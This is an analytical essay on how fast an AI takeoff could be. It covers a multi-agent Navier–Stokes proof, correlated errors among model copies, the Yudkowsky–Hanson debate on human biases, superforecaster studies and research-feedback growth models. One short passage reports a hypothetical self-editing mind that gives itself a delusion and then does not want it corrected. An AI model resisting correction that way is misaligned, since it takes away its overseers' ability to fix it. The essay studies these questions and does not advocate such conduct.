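In September 2026, OpenAI used many AI agents in parallel to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An agent here is a running copy of a model that pursues a task on its own. Mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether smooth three-dimensional motion could break down under these equations, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians showed that it can.

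Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's figures. The agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and another model then took 17 hours to write it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. (The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had spent almost a year on related problems with Levent Alpöge, disputes the credit, while OpenAI says it saw none of their work before they released it.)

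If all 10,000 agents worked the whole time, they did about a century of uninterrupted work in under four days. They produced some 130 billion tokens, or about 41 per second for each agent, roughly ten times as fast as people speak. They also sent 2.7 million messages, only about one per agent every 20 minutes, which suggests that they did most of their work separately.

The search for a proof suits parallel work unusually well, because agents can try many approaches at once and only one has to succeed. Still, a century of work split among 10,000 agents is not the same as a century of work by one mathematician, because no agent could build on a result that another had yet to find.

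None of this required the agents to be free of human biases. Lean would have rejected a faulty argument even if an agent had been far too confident in it.

Running so many copies is expensive, even though making them is not. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million. (OpenAI used an unreleased model, and its actual costs are unknown.)

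### What designers have to add

Memory is one advantage that needs suitable hardware but doesn't come with it automatically. Sotala expected extra parallel power to act like a larger working memory, allowing a mind to follow more trains of thought and weigh more factors in a decision, but whether it does depends on the design. Leading language models can process hundreds of pages of text at once, far more than a person can keep in mind. Their long-term memory is weaker, because a model normally retains nothing from a conversation unless its developers give it somewhere to store notes.

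Copies of an AGI could also cooperate better than people. Drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, Sotala explains that large groups of self-interested people often fail to get things that would benefit them all, because each member hopes that the others will do the work. Copies that share one goal and have no interests of their own would avoid this problem. They should also misunderstand one another less often than people do, because they attach the same meanings to words.

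Copies do not necessarily cooperate, however. Copies of an emulated person might compete for work, as people do. Copies of a language model may not compete, but someone still has to divide up the task, stop the copies from duplicating work and combine the results. Developers have made good progress on this, as the Navier–Stokes proof shows.

Human organisations already have some of these advantages. Sotala cites James Bach's view that companies, governments and universities are intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, and that AGI would therefore increase their power without changing its nature. Sotala replies that an organisation can do more at once by hiring more people, but its members cannot think faster. Organisations also become less efficient as they grow. Peer review can correct some of their members' biases, but groupthink can introduce new ones.

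### What requires a mind that is easy to edit

Sharing skills could be an enormous advantage if designers can separate one skill from the rest of a mind. Once one AGI had mastered surgery, every other AGI could install that skill as a module. Language models already have part of this advantage, because every copy of an updated model can do what the developer trained it to do, whereas human teachers have to start again with each class. But developers cannot simply cut a skill out of one model and insert it into a different one. They usually have to train the second model as well, or give it written instructions.

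An AGI might also design mental abilities that no person has. Sotala describes Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", a sense for computer code. Just as people see a blue object as blue under both yellow and red light, a mind with this sense would perceive two programs as the same if they did the same thing by different methods. Current models learn to read code from examples and have not designed a new sense for themselves.

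Better algorithms can bring very large gains. Sotala reports that computers became about 43 million times faster at a standard production-planning problem between 1988 and 2003. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. This example shows that a program can be very far from the best possible without anyone realising it, but it does not show that an AGI could improve its own intelligence nearly as much, because human programmers made these improvements on a well-defined problem.

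A system that did not understand its own design could still experiment by making thousands of altered copies of itself, testing them for a long time and keeping the best. Current models cannot reliably rewrite themselves in this way, for the same reasons they cannot simply edit out their biases.

Being able to edit oneself is also a risk, because a mind that could easily remove its biases could add new ones just as easily. Sotala gives the example of an upload that is distressed by the deaths of its friends and gives itself the delusion that they are still alive. It might then not want to correct the delusion.

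### Why "human-level" is an unclear starting line

Takeoff starts at roughly human-level general ability, but an AI system's abilities do not all reach human level at the same time. Suppose a system counts as an AGI once it matches people at recalling facts, writing programs and planning long projects, and the amount of each it can do in a day doubles every year. It matches people at recall in year 0, at programming in year 5 and at planning in year 8. It therefore becomes an AGI in year 8, when it already programs eight times as fast as a person and recalls facts 256 times as fast.

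Real abilities do not improve this regularly, and many have no natural unit of measurement. But the same thing will happen whenever some abilities develop well before others. Current systems have very uneven abilities. OpenAI's model found a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for decades, while Walsh expected even GPT-6 Astra to fail at some things a child can do.

Forecasters who agree about how AI will develop could still disagree about how long takeoff will last. One might start counting when a system's average ability passes the human average, and another when its weakest important ability does. The second forecaster would start counting later and so predict a shorter takeoff. This problem hardly arises with a brain emulation running at normal speed, because it would start with the same mixture of strengths and weaknesses as the person it was copied from.

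Reasoning biases could determine when a system becomes an AGI. If judgement is the last important ability to reach human level, the system will already have most of its other advantages by then. It would start takeoff with human biases but far greater speed, knowledge and numbers than humans have.

### Copying a mind copies its errors

Ten thousand copies of an AGI can do 10,000 separate tasks, but if they tend to make the same mistakes, asking all of them the same question is little better than asking one.

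The formula for this uses the correlation between the errors of any two judgements, written ρ. A correlation of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they always go up and down together. Averaging *n* equally reliable judgements reduces random error only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 judgements are equivalent to 10,000 / 1,000.9, or about 10, independent judgements. A million would also be equivalent to about 10, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

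As with the guesses of parcel weights, averaging cannot remove a shared bias, so the mean squared error of the average is

bias² + variance × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Suppose copies of an AGI estimate how long experiments will take. Their estimates are too low by six days on average, and the errors have a standard deviation of ten days.

| Judgements averaged | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
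| One | 11.7 days |
| 10,000, with a correlation of 0.1 | 6.8 days |
| 10,000, independent | 6.0 days |

Averaging even 10,000 independent judgements does not reduce the six-day bias. Identical copies that receive the same question and use no randomness will all give the same answer, so their average is no better than a single judgement.

The formula applies to averaged judgements, not to total output. If each copy ran its own experiment, 10,000 copies would still complete 10,000 experiments, though all of them would finish late.

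### How similar are different models' errors?

A correlation of 0.1 is probably too optimistic for copies of one model, because errors are much more strongly correlated than that even across models from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. Across 1,000 questions, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judgements were worth only about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. Step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation to 0.46.

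By a rougher estimate, a panel of ten people was worth four to six independent judgements. The comparison somewhat favours people, since human opinion also set the standard. But the models still made similar errors on questions where at least 80 percent of the people agreed, so ambiguous questions were not the main cause.

More capable models may share even more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. The more accurate the two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. One possible reason is that better models have stopped making careless mistakes, so most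 of their remaining errors come from misleading questions or from their shared training text.

Some of the shared errors may be human ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o and two other older models on 568 forecasting questions and found that all three overestimated how often the answer would be "yes". On questions settled before the release of ChatGPT, the models' biases varied across five subject areas much as human forecasters' biases did (correlation 0.87). This fits the idea that the models learned the biases from human text, but five subject areas are too few to be sure, and the resemblance disappeared on later questions.

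The three models' errors had a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. The gap may be exaggerated because Spiro measured each error as the difference between a probability and the outcome. By that measure, two forecasters who sensibly gave every coin toss a 50 percent chance would have perfectly correlated errors.

Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studies how often two models accept the same false claim. If each model accepts 20 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 4 percent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 9.8 percent, and with a correlation of 0.26 it is 8.2 percent.

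The researchers tested 15 models, using simple programs to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of program, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of program, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as how different the models were.

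### Voting and checking

When several models make the same mistake, they can outvote a model that has the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models the same legal questions. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

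Copies are much more valuable when their answers can be checked reliably. If an attempt at a proof has a one in 5,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have about an 86 percent chance of producing at least one correct proof. A vote among the copies would be useless because nearly all the attempts fail, but the proof checker Lean can identify a correct one. An AGI with many copies should therefore have a much greater advantage in mathematics than in deciding which research project to fund, where no program can check the answer.

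Checking cannot help if every copy fails on the same problem, though. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or about 5 percent. A statistical model that accounted for the correlation between every pair of models predicted only 2.3 percent. Estimates based on pairwise correlations can therefore understate how often a whole group fails together, and copies of a single AGI would probably fail together more often than 67 different models do.

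## Are human biases a reason to expect a fast takeoff?

If people reason badly, a machine could reason much better, and there would be no obvious reason for AI progress to slow down at human level. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) makes this argument as part of its case for a fast takeoff. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on takeoff speed in 2008, thinks human biases are much weaker evidence for a fast takeoff.

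### Yudkowsky's argument

Psychologists have found so many faults in human thinking that Yudkowsky considers the mind poorly designed in many respects. People play chess with visual systems that evolved to spot tigers, and write programs with brains that evolved to make bows and arrows. Their brains have about 100 trillion processing elements, yet they fail a logic puzzle about four cards at the first attempt. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "great visible headroom" above the human level. Even without this evidence, he sees no known reason for building better minds to become much harder just after AI matches ours.

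Yudkowsky admits that no single study shows the human mind to be so badly designed, and that people get this impression from long familiarity with the research. Biases are also only part of the reason for his confidence in a fast takeoff, and much of the rest comes from how human intelligence evolved.

The argument from human biases to a fast takeoff depends on three claims: that reasoning can improve well beyond human level, that AI can get there with little work, and that getting there speeds up further improvement. Even if much better reasoning is possible, it could take decades of work to achieve. AI could also achieve it quickly without making the next improvement any easier. Research on biases is mainly evidence for the first claim.

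### Useful biases and biased machines

*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's 15 reasons to doubt a sudden intelligence explosion. Hanson is arguing against a scenario narrower than a fast takeoff, in which one small team's AI outgrows the rest of the world economy within days to months. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson has predicted that the world economy could double every month to every year once AI does much of the work. People might struggle to correct mistakes in such an economy even if no single system dominated it.

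Two of Hanson's reasons concern biases directly. One is that many human biases, possibly including the tendency to overrate one's own chances, are useful adaptations to a complicated social life. A person who lost all their biases would therefore gain less than one might expect from a list of human errors.

Yudkowsky has a good answer to this, because a bias that helps people win allies need not help them do research. If our brains adapted mostly to understanding and outwitting other people, as he believes, a mind built for science could do better without some of these adaptations. But AIs may also have to win trust. Hanson suggests in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* (2008) that they could open up parts of their minds to prove that they believe what they say. He also warns that self-deception might then move into the process that forms their beliefs, so AIs would need to keep records of how they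 formed them.

Hanson also expects very smart AI to keep showing many biases. The 2026 experiments support this so far, since leading models still anchor and give too much weight to the first search result. These models became very capable despite such errors, which is a reason to doubt both that biases put a low limit on AI progress and that removing them would transform it.

Hanson states most of the reasons on his list in a line or less. A reader of Muehlhauser's post complained that the works Hanson cites do not support such strong statements, and Muehlhauser agreed.

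### How much better are the best human forecasters?

The gap between ordinary and excellent human reasoners roughly shows how much room for improvement there is within the human range. From 2011 to 2015, the Good Judgment Project asked thousands of volunteers to forecast world events, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. Each year, the project named its most accurate 2 percent "superforecasters" and let them work together the following year.

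Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* compares the two groups by their Brier scores, which measure the error of probability forecasts. On its scale, a perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.5. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.08 if the event happens and 1.28 if it does not.

In the first year, superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other forecasters 0.37. Compared with someone who always answers 50 percent, the others had about a quarter less error and the superforecasters had half as much. The project picked the superforecasters for their first-year results, so luck could have exaggerated this gap. But their score improved to 0.07 in the second year, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that they stayed accurate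 for two years running instead of slipping back towards the average.

Superforecasters could also see further ahead. Across all four years of the tournament, they were more accurate 300 days before an event than regular forecasters were at 100 days, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. AI Impacts warns that this might not hold for other kinds of question. Skill also has a limited range, since the accuracy of political forecasts falls towards chance at three to five years, according to a book by Dan Gardner and the project's leader, Philip Tetlock, that Sotala cites.

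These results support Yudkowsky's claim that there is room for improvement. Superforecasters have ordinary human brains, so if they can do this much better, typical human judgement is well short of what is possible. Other writers have argued that the world is so unpredictable that extra intelligence becomes nearly useless beyond some point. Sotala replies that such limits exist, but that there is no evidence that people are close to them.

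### Why fewer biases explain only part of the gap

Superforecasters are better for several reasons. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a statistical model to separate three of them. It illustrates them with a game in which people estimate the chance that two tosses of a fair coin will both give heads, which is 25 percent. Someone who wrongly believes that the coin gives heads 60 percent of the time will answer 36 percent, which is bias. Someone who sees the first toss can correctly answer 50 percent if it was heads and 0 percent if it was tails, which is information. Someone who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one will also answer 50 or 0 percent. These answers average 25 percent, so they have no bias, but they vary with an irrelevant toss, which is noise.

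The table shows how much each factor reduced the error score, as a percentage of the score of untrained forecasters who worked alone. The forecasts date from 30 days before the outcome.

| | After training in probability | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Less bias | 0.8% | 15.0% |
| More information | 0.0% | 8.1% |
| Less noise | 6.2% | 23.5% |

In this model, lower bias accounts for about a third of the superforecasters' advantage, and lower noise for half. The training course warned people about overconfidence, confirmation bias and the neglect of base rates, but nearly all its benefit came from making their forecasts less noisy.

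The model probably understates the importance of biases, because "bias" in the model means only a tendency to rate changes in the world as too likely or too unlikely. Overconfident forecasts, which are too close to 0 or 100 percent, count as noise, although most psychologists would call overconfidence a bias. The estimate for bias is also uncertain. Satopää and colleagues are virtually sure that superforecasters had less noise than untrained individuals, but 90 percent sure that they had less bias.

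Good forecasting also depends on effort and circumstances. Mellers and colleagues attribute the superforecasters' success to their abilities, thinking styles, skill at the task and motivation, and to the stimulating environment of the elite teams. Sotala describes how one of them, Bill Flack, estimated the chance that investigators would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Flack first found out whether polonium would still be detectable after several years. Then he considered separately whether Israel might have poisoned Arafat, whether a Palestinian enemy might have, and whether someone might have contaminated the body later to frame Israel. An AGI could investigate all these possibilities at once, and would gain by doing so even if it had every human bias.

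AI may already have closed much of the gap between ordinary and excellent forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters on the institute's own test. The institute's earlier *How well can large language models predict the future?* had projected that this would happen in late 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the test doesn't compare AI with people who are still forecasting.

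Part of the test may also measure skill poorly, because some questions come with a prediction market price, which is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had clearly beaten the price they were given.

If the institute is right, an AGI developed from these models would already forecast as well as the best humans when takeoff began. The improvement from ordinary to excellent human judgement would then have happened before takeoff and could not speed it up. Any later gains would have to come from surpassing the best human forecasters, and the tournament does not measure how far that is possible.

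### Can AI reach the room cheaply?

Yudkowsky's evidence that better minds are not too hard to build comes mainly from evolution, which has no foresight and tries changes more or less blindly. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the last, progress should have slowed to a crawl. But evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. (Yudkowsky calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified".)

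The growth of the human brain also suggests, according to Yudkowsky, that better methods of thinking made a larger brain more worthwhile. The brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had brought little benefit, the brain could have shrunk as its methods improved, saving energy. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

This is evidence about intelligence in general, and it is weaker evidence about biases. The same process that enlarged the brain left the biases in place. Evolution may have kept some because they were useful, or because more accurate reasoning would not have helped our ancestors have more children. An engineer with other aims might remove those easily. But others may have survived because they are very hard to remove without damaging something else. For most biases, nobody knows which explanation is right.

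Hanson doubts that a few clever changes could produce a much better mind. In the passage Muehlhauser reproduces, he compares brains to cities and ecosystems, where overall design matters less than "a mass of capable detail". Copying Tokyo's street plan would not make a town as productive as Tokyo. Hanson adds that in 60 years of AI research, high-level architecture had made only a modest difference to how well systems performed.

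*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) discusses a historical test of this idea. In 1962, the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968, his team showed a thousand professionals the first computer mouse they had ever seen, along with video conferencing and linked documents. The team understood the future of computing unusually well and had a plan for improving its own tools, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

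Hanson's explanation is that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Even seeing modern software demonstrated would not have helped Engelbart much. If minds are like tools in this respect, removing anchoring or overconfidence would be one of thousands of useful changes, and no single change would start an intelligence explosion.

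Yudkowsky's best reply is that better tools did not give Engelbart a better brain. Farming, science and computers all made people more productive, but nobody could use those gains to speed up their neurons or rewrite the brain's basic methods. An AI could use its gains to improve the mind that produced them, perhaps very quickly. If an AI can reinvest its gains every hour, and each hour multiplies its ability by 1.001, its ability will grow about 6,300-fold in a year if that rate holds. That is far more than it would gain from a single investment that multiplies its ability by 100 over the same year.

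Hanson can answer that reinvestment does not reduce the number of small insights an AI needs. If it needs thousands, it might improve itself continually and still progress slowly, while competitors copy what it learns. Language models give both sides some support. Their abilities depend on an enormous amount of detail, as Hanson would expect, but a general training method extracts much of that detail from text without engineers supplying it piece by piece.

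### Would fewer biases speed up further improvement?

Removing a bias speeds up AI research only if the bias was holding it back. Yudkowsky gives an example in which a large saving achieves nothing. A meal consists of a hot dog and a bun. Each bun takes one unit of work, while the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, the third three, and so on. Nine meals therefore take 54 units, 45 for the hot dogs and nine for the buns. If a machine took over making the buns, the cook would save nine units, but the tenth hot dog takes ten, so the cook still couldn't make a tenth meal with 54 units. Similarly, an AI with perfect judgement might get little more done if it was short of computing power for its experiments.

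Improvements can also make one another more valuable. Yudkowsky points out that paying $1 million to make every process 1 percent more efficient would be a terrible investment for a $10 million company but a great one for a $1 billion company. Similarly, correcting slight overconfidence might not be worth the effort in one weak system but could be well worth it in 10,000 capable copies.

Yudkowsky expects a self-improving system either to stall until someone helps it or to enter rapid growth, with few systems in between. But rapid growth needs a continuing supply of improvements, and removing a bias is a one-time gain. Even removing every bias could only start rapid growth, which would then need better algorithms or more computing power to continue.

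Yudkowsky considers a similar objection about language, that speech and writing may have brought an enormous gain that no later mind can repeat, by letting people accumulate knowledge across generations. He replies that we may have realised only a small part of this gain, since people cannot copy skills directly between minds as AIs might. This reply does not work for biases, because once a bias has been eliminated, there is no more of it to remove.

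Hanson also questioned whether freedom from error should change economic forecasts. Yudkowsky had complained that Hanson treated AIs as "little black boxes", much like people but cheaper and more numerous. Hanson replied in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* that economists' simplest models already assume agents who know everything and make no mental mistakes. To a first approximation, economists can't tell whether the agents in such a model are people or AIs. Hanson was willing to add features to these models that only AIs have, such as making copies or running at different speeds.

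This reply leaves out a possible gain. Economists assume perfect reasoning for simplicity, but the productivity figures in their models come from real people, who make mistakes. If mistakes waste a fifth of all research effort, the figures already include that loss, and the models will not predict the 25 percent rise in output when researchers stop making mistakes. That rise would happen only once, however. Yudkowsky was more concerned with what would happen when agents began to redesign their own minds, which a model with fixed agents leaves out.

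### Fast hardware and minds that are easy to edit

How suddenly the gains arrive depends on Sotala's two conditions, fast hardware and minds that are easy to modify. More computing power gives a mind enough capacity to replace a rough shortcut with a careful calculation, but the mind must also be able to find the shortcut and change it.

Suppose an AGI has ten separate biases, each of which lowers its output by 10 percent. Together they reduce its output to 35 percent of what it could be, so removing them all would make it almost three times as productive. If the system is hard to edit and each bias takes a year to remove, its output will grow by about 11 percent a year for a decade. If someone instead invents a way to remove all ten in a week, the same total gain will come in that week.

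Human biases at the start do not guarantee a slow takeoff. Sotala describes digital minds that stay relatively weak for a long time, until a breakthrough in hardware or software suddenly makes them much more powerful. By then, people might have concluded that AI was nothing to worry about. Several groups of AIs might also keep one another in check until something upset the balance. Hardware could keep improving in the meantime, so a late discovery about how to edit minds would be applied with far more computing power than an early one.

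It may also be impossible to work out how a mind will behave from the rules that govern its parts. If so, an AI would have to improve itself by trial and error, which Sotala expects to be slower but still possible.

### Would a mind that is hard to edit be safer?

If takeoff speed depends partly on how easily an AGI can change itself, developers could try to slow takeoff by choosing a design that is hard to change. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord tentatively suggest this as a reason to prefer neuromorphic AGI, whose design imitates the brain.

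They think that a takeoff lasting years or decades is more likely to go well than one lasting months or less. Safety researchers could study the kind of AI that had actually arrived, instead of guessing what it would be like. Growing public concern might also lead people to do hundreds of times as much safety work as before. Competitors would have time to catch up, so one faulty system would be less likely to decide the outcome.

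Other researchers had opposed brain-inspired designs because they would be harder to understand and control than an AGI with a clear internal structure. Cotton-Barratt and Ord agree that these problems would make a fast takeoff more dangerous. But the AGI would have the same difficulty understanding itself, so it might be less able to improve itself quickly. A brain-inspired AGI might also start with more human biases than a hand-designed one and find them harder to remove.

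Whether an opaque design is safer than a clear one depends on how much it reduces the chance of a fast takeoff. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a slow takeoff goes well 90 percent of the time with either design, while a fast one goes well 50 percent of the time with a clear design and 30 percent with an opaque one. If the clear design has a 60 percent chance of a fast takeoff, its overall chance of a good outcome is 66 percent. The opaque design does better only if its chance of a fast takeoff is below 40 percent. At 50 percent, its overall chance of a good outcome would be 60 percent, and the clear design would be safer.

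Language models are a reason to doubt that opacity slows progress this much. Developers already improve on these opaque models by training successors, and an AGI that could not edit itself might do the same. Opacity would then make the AGI harder for people to control but do much less to delay takeoff.

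## How much would starting biases change takeoff speed in a growth model?

In a simple growth model, a bias that wastes half of all research effort lengthens takeoff by about 40 percent, but it does not determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. A bias that changes as AI improves can matter more. Progress can look exactly like the start of an intelligence explosion while such a bias is disappearing.

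### The software feedback loop

AI systems that can do AI research add to the research workforce. If they make AI software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who then look for the next improvement. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three feedback loops that could drive an intelligence explosion, and treat this software loop as the classic one. However, feedback alone is not enough to cause an explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better computer chips have long powered better chip-design tools.

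Two things weaken the loop. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the rate of progress. Ideas also get harder to find, because researchers tend to use up the easy ones first.

The returns to software research, r, determine whether the loop can overcome both. This is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time research input doubles. If r is above 1, doubling research input more than doubles the number of AI researchers, and each improvement comes sooner than the last. If r is below 1, improvements come more and more slowly unless people add chips or staff.

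### Adding bias to the model

Bias can enter this loop as a share of wasted effort:

yearly growth rate of A = k × (qA)^λ × A^(−β).

A is the level of AI software, set to 1 when takeoff begins. The number of chips is fixed, so the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A. Bias wastes some of their effort, and q is the share that remains. If overconfident researchers spend half their time on ideas they should have dropped, q is 0.5.

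The other three numbers describe research itself. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers helps. With λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and k sets the overall pace.

Without q, this is an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how it applies to AI research. Doubling A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β because the remaining ideas are harder. Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, which is the same as saying that r = λ/β is greater than 1. The share q has no effect on this condition as long as it stays constant. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 in exactly the same cases.)

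### A bias that never changes

As an illustration with invented numbers, let k = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, so that r is 1.25 and growth accelerates. The time needed for a thousandfold improvement in software is

10 × (1 − 1000^(−0.1)) / √q years.

This is about 5.0 years without bias (q = 1) and 7.1 years if bias wastes half the effort (q = 0.5). The first doubling takes 8.0 months without bias and 11.4 months with it. In both cases, each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the one before, so bias lengthens every doubling by the same proportion.

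Losing half the effort reduces progress by less than half because some of the lost work would have been duplication. In general, the bias makes takeoff 1/q^λ times as long, where q is the share of effort that isn't wasted and a lower λ means more duplication. With λ = 0.5, wasting a fifth of the effort makes takeoff 12 percent longer, and the bias would have to waste 99 percent to make it ten times as long.

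This calculation treats a biased workforce as a smaller one. Biases could slow progress more than that if copies of an AGI make the same errors and all pursue the same bad idea, because adding copies would then help less and λ would be lower. If λ fell from 0.5 to 0.35 in this example, r would drop from 1.25 to about 0.88, and growth would slow instead of accelerating.

### A bias that disappears

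Suppose, again as an illustration, that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster, with β = 0.6. Then r is only 0.83, so growth should slow down. But the AI also becomes less biased as its software improves. The share q starts at 0.5 and rises as 0.5 × A^0.4 until it reaches 1, when no bias is left.

Growth accelerates at first, because the fall in waste more than makes up for new ideas getting harder to find. After about two and a quarter years, A reaches 5.7 and q reaches 1, and growth slows from then on. The table compares this with the earlier example, in which half the effort is always wasted.

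| Doubling of software | Constant bias, r = 1.25 | Disappearing bias, r = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 11.4 months | 11.4 months |
| Second | 10.6 months | 10.6 months |
| Third | 9.9 months | 10.1 months |
| Fifth | 8.6 months | 11.4 months |
| Tenth | 6.1 months | 16.1 months |

Until A reaches 5.7, the two cases are identical, so someone who watched only the speed of progress could not tell whether an intelligence explosion had begun or a bias was wearing off. The cases differ after that because q cannot rise above 1, which means removing the bias can double the system's useful effort only once.

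The second example also shows that a starting bias matters little if the system soon loses it. Such a system takes 10.3 years to improve a thousandfold, about four months longer than the 10.0 years for a system that was never biased. A system that always wastes half its effort takes 14.1 years.

AI research has already had gains that it cannot repeat. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mentions removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. Once developers had corrected that balance, they could not get the same kind of gain again.

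*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) predicts temporary "growth spurts" in AI progress for similar reasons. One of its examples is a kernel, a piece of low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If a kernel uses the chip at 50 percent efficiency, better code can at most double its speed. The feedback loop can therefore be strong enough to sustain acceleration today but too weak once the parts that are easy to improve have reached their limits.

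Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong the loop is now, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI benchmarks. Progress would accelerate without extra chips or people if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's engineers reported becoming four times as productive with AI, or 9 percent more productive per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, but also that the gain per point has been rising.

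Removing a bias could temporarily push this figure over the threshold. If the removal doubled useful research while the index rose by four points, it alone would add 19 percent per point. The figure would then fall back, so a few readings above the threshold would be weak evidence of a lasting change.

### A bias that gets worse

Bias could also grow as AI improves. For example, projects might become larger and take longer to give results, leaving an overconfident system with less feedback to correct it. If q fell by 13 percent with each doubling of software (q proportional to A^(−0.2)), that would be just enough to stop growth from accelerating in the first example, where λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4. Each doubling would then take as long as the last.

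A falling waste share can speed up growth only until q reaches 1, but q can keep falling towards zero for as long as the bias gets worse. In this example, q would be a quarter of its starting value after ten doublings. Unlike a bias that slowly disappears, one that slowly worsens could therefore change the long-run course of takeoff.

### Published estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast research input has grown. Tadepalli, for example, uses figures that correspond to software becoming about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. Measured in doublings, the ratio of these growth rates is r = 1.07, so each doubling of research input makes AI software about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the loop needs to keep going.

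Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. Their report came from the research organisation Forethought, as did a second one in 2025 by Davidson and Houlden on how quick and big such an explosion would be. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made separate estimates for several areas of AI, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho had earlier studied computer chess. Tadepalli brings their figures together:

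| Estimate | Based on | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | none given | 1–4 |

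Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. Ho and Whitfill warn that the measures of both research input and software progress are very imperfect. So the estimates are compatible with both an intelligence explosion that continues and one that dies out.

None of these estimates has a separate term for bias, and a constant bias would not change them. If human researchers wasted half their effort in both 2023 and 2024, their useful effort still grew as fast as their total effort. An AGI with the same biases as its makers would therefore start at roughly the level assumed in these models, while one without them would start with a higher q and progress faster with the same r.

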